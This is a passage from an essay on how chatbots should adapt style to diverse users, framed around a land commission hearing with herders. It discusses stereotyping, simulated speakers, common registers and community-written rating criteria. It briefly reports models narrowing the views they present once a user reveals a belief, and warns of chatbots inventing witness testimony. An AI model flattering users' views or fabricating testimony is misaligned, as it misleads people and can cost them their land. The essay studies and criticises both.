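Borah and colleagues also asked 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States about such situations. People agreed least when the scenario was set in their own country, perhaps because they know how often their neighbours ignore a custom but accept an unfamiliar one as described. The models predicted poorly which situations people disagreed about, with a correlation of at most 0.24. Telling the models the participants' country, age and gender brought Qwen's and OLMo's answers closer to the participants'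 but moved DeepSeek's further away.

### Stereotypes, flattery and invented witnesses

A name or a dialect is an even weaker clue to the style a user wants than a country is. Most of the AAL speakers in the chatbot studies preferred replies in standard English, so answering them in AAL would usually have been the wrong choice. Family background can also mislead, since a herder's daughter may be a lawyer who wants the statute.

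Simulated speakers have a similar problem. *The Empty Chair* (Fulay and Roy, 2025) describes a tool that listened to a 19-person student assembly on campus sustainability and generated comments on behalf of groups not in the room. Participants said the comments raised perspectives they hadn't considered but were sometimes too general. A simulated herder might likewise talk about "our way of life" instead of something as specific as the second well the elder talked about.

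Matching a user's style could also lead a model to agree with them. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) found that models covered a narrower range of views once a user had revealed what they believed. Someone who writes angrily about the lease reveals a belief through tone alone, and a chatbot that answers in the same tone may leave out the company's offer of compensation. This is a good reason to separate style from content. Developers could test whether a model does this by having two users with opposite views ask the same question, first in the same style and then in different styles. The answers should contain the same facts each time.

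The objection to personal voices is stronger, but it justifies limiting testimony rather than leaving it out. A story can persuade people of something false, and a chatbot has no experiences to testify to. *Cultural Adaptation in Large Language Models for Political Discourse* (2026) warns about persuasive text "detached from accountable sources". In a land dispute, an elder's memory of a well may be evidence, and somebody could lose their land because of an invented well. So a chatbot should quote real accounts and say who gave them, where and when, as a newspaper would. The commission can then question the elder, and readers can judge how likely he is to be right about the disputed point. Where no such account exists, the chatbot should say so or label its story as fiction.

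### The case for a common register

Suppose the land commission holds a hearing with herders who speak two different languages, the company's agronomists and lawyers from the ministry. If each had prepared with a chatbot that wrote in their favourite style, they might struggle to compare what they had read. One group may not understand a proverb that another finds decisive. Short sentences, explicit claims and explained terms help everyone, especially people reading in a second language.

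*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) argues that language models can help marginalised groups in this way, by turning personal stories into structured arguments that officials understand. With such help, only the herder's language changes, not the ministry's, and the commission may never hear about the grave or the drought. Still, it would be hard to tell a herder that the help is unfair if it wins the case. The same work also proposes using models to simplify messages from institutions, which would put some of the burden of adapting on the ministry.

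A common register doesn't have to be institutional, either. "We brought our cattle to this well in the drought, and my father is buried beside it" is plain and explicit, and it is still the elder's testimony. Sanders and Young's objections apply to a register that removes the speaker, and much less to one in which everybody has to explain themselves. A chatbot preparing papers for the commission could put the elder's original words next to the plain version, so that readers could see what the rewriting changed.

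### Guessing, asking, or letting communities write the criteria

Guessing requires no effort from the user and is reasonable when a mistake is easy to correct, as with units. The safest clues are in the conversation itself. Giving a short, plain answer to someone who writes in short, plain sentences relies on a modest inference from what they did, whereas choosing proverbs because of their surname relies on an inference about who they are.

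Asking the user is more respectful and takes one extra message. The chatbot could offer a summary of the law, accounts from people on both sides, or help with making a case. Short samples would probably work better than labels such as "formal" or "personal", since stated preferences were a weak guide in PRISM. Asking every time would be tiresome, so the chatbot should ask only in cases like the lease, where the styles carry different information.

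Neither method changes the reward model's standard for a good answer. Changing it would require communities to write some of the rating criteria. Sorensen and colleagues suggest something close to this, a jury built for a particular purpose, such as a panel of under-represented users whose judgements guide the moderation of an online forum. A herders' association might decide that a good account of a land claim names the place, says who was there and explains how the speaker knows. An encyclopedia's summary could fail these standards of evidence.

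The association's leaders might not speak for younger herders or women, and Borah and colleagues' results suggest that members would disagree about their own customs. Developers should therefore test the criteria on members who had no part in writing them, and publish how much those members disagreed. The association would also need to supply some good examples for raters to compare. Members who dislike the result could still ask the chatbot for something else.
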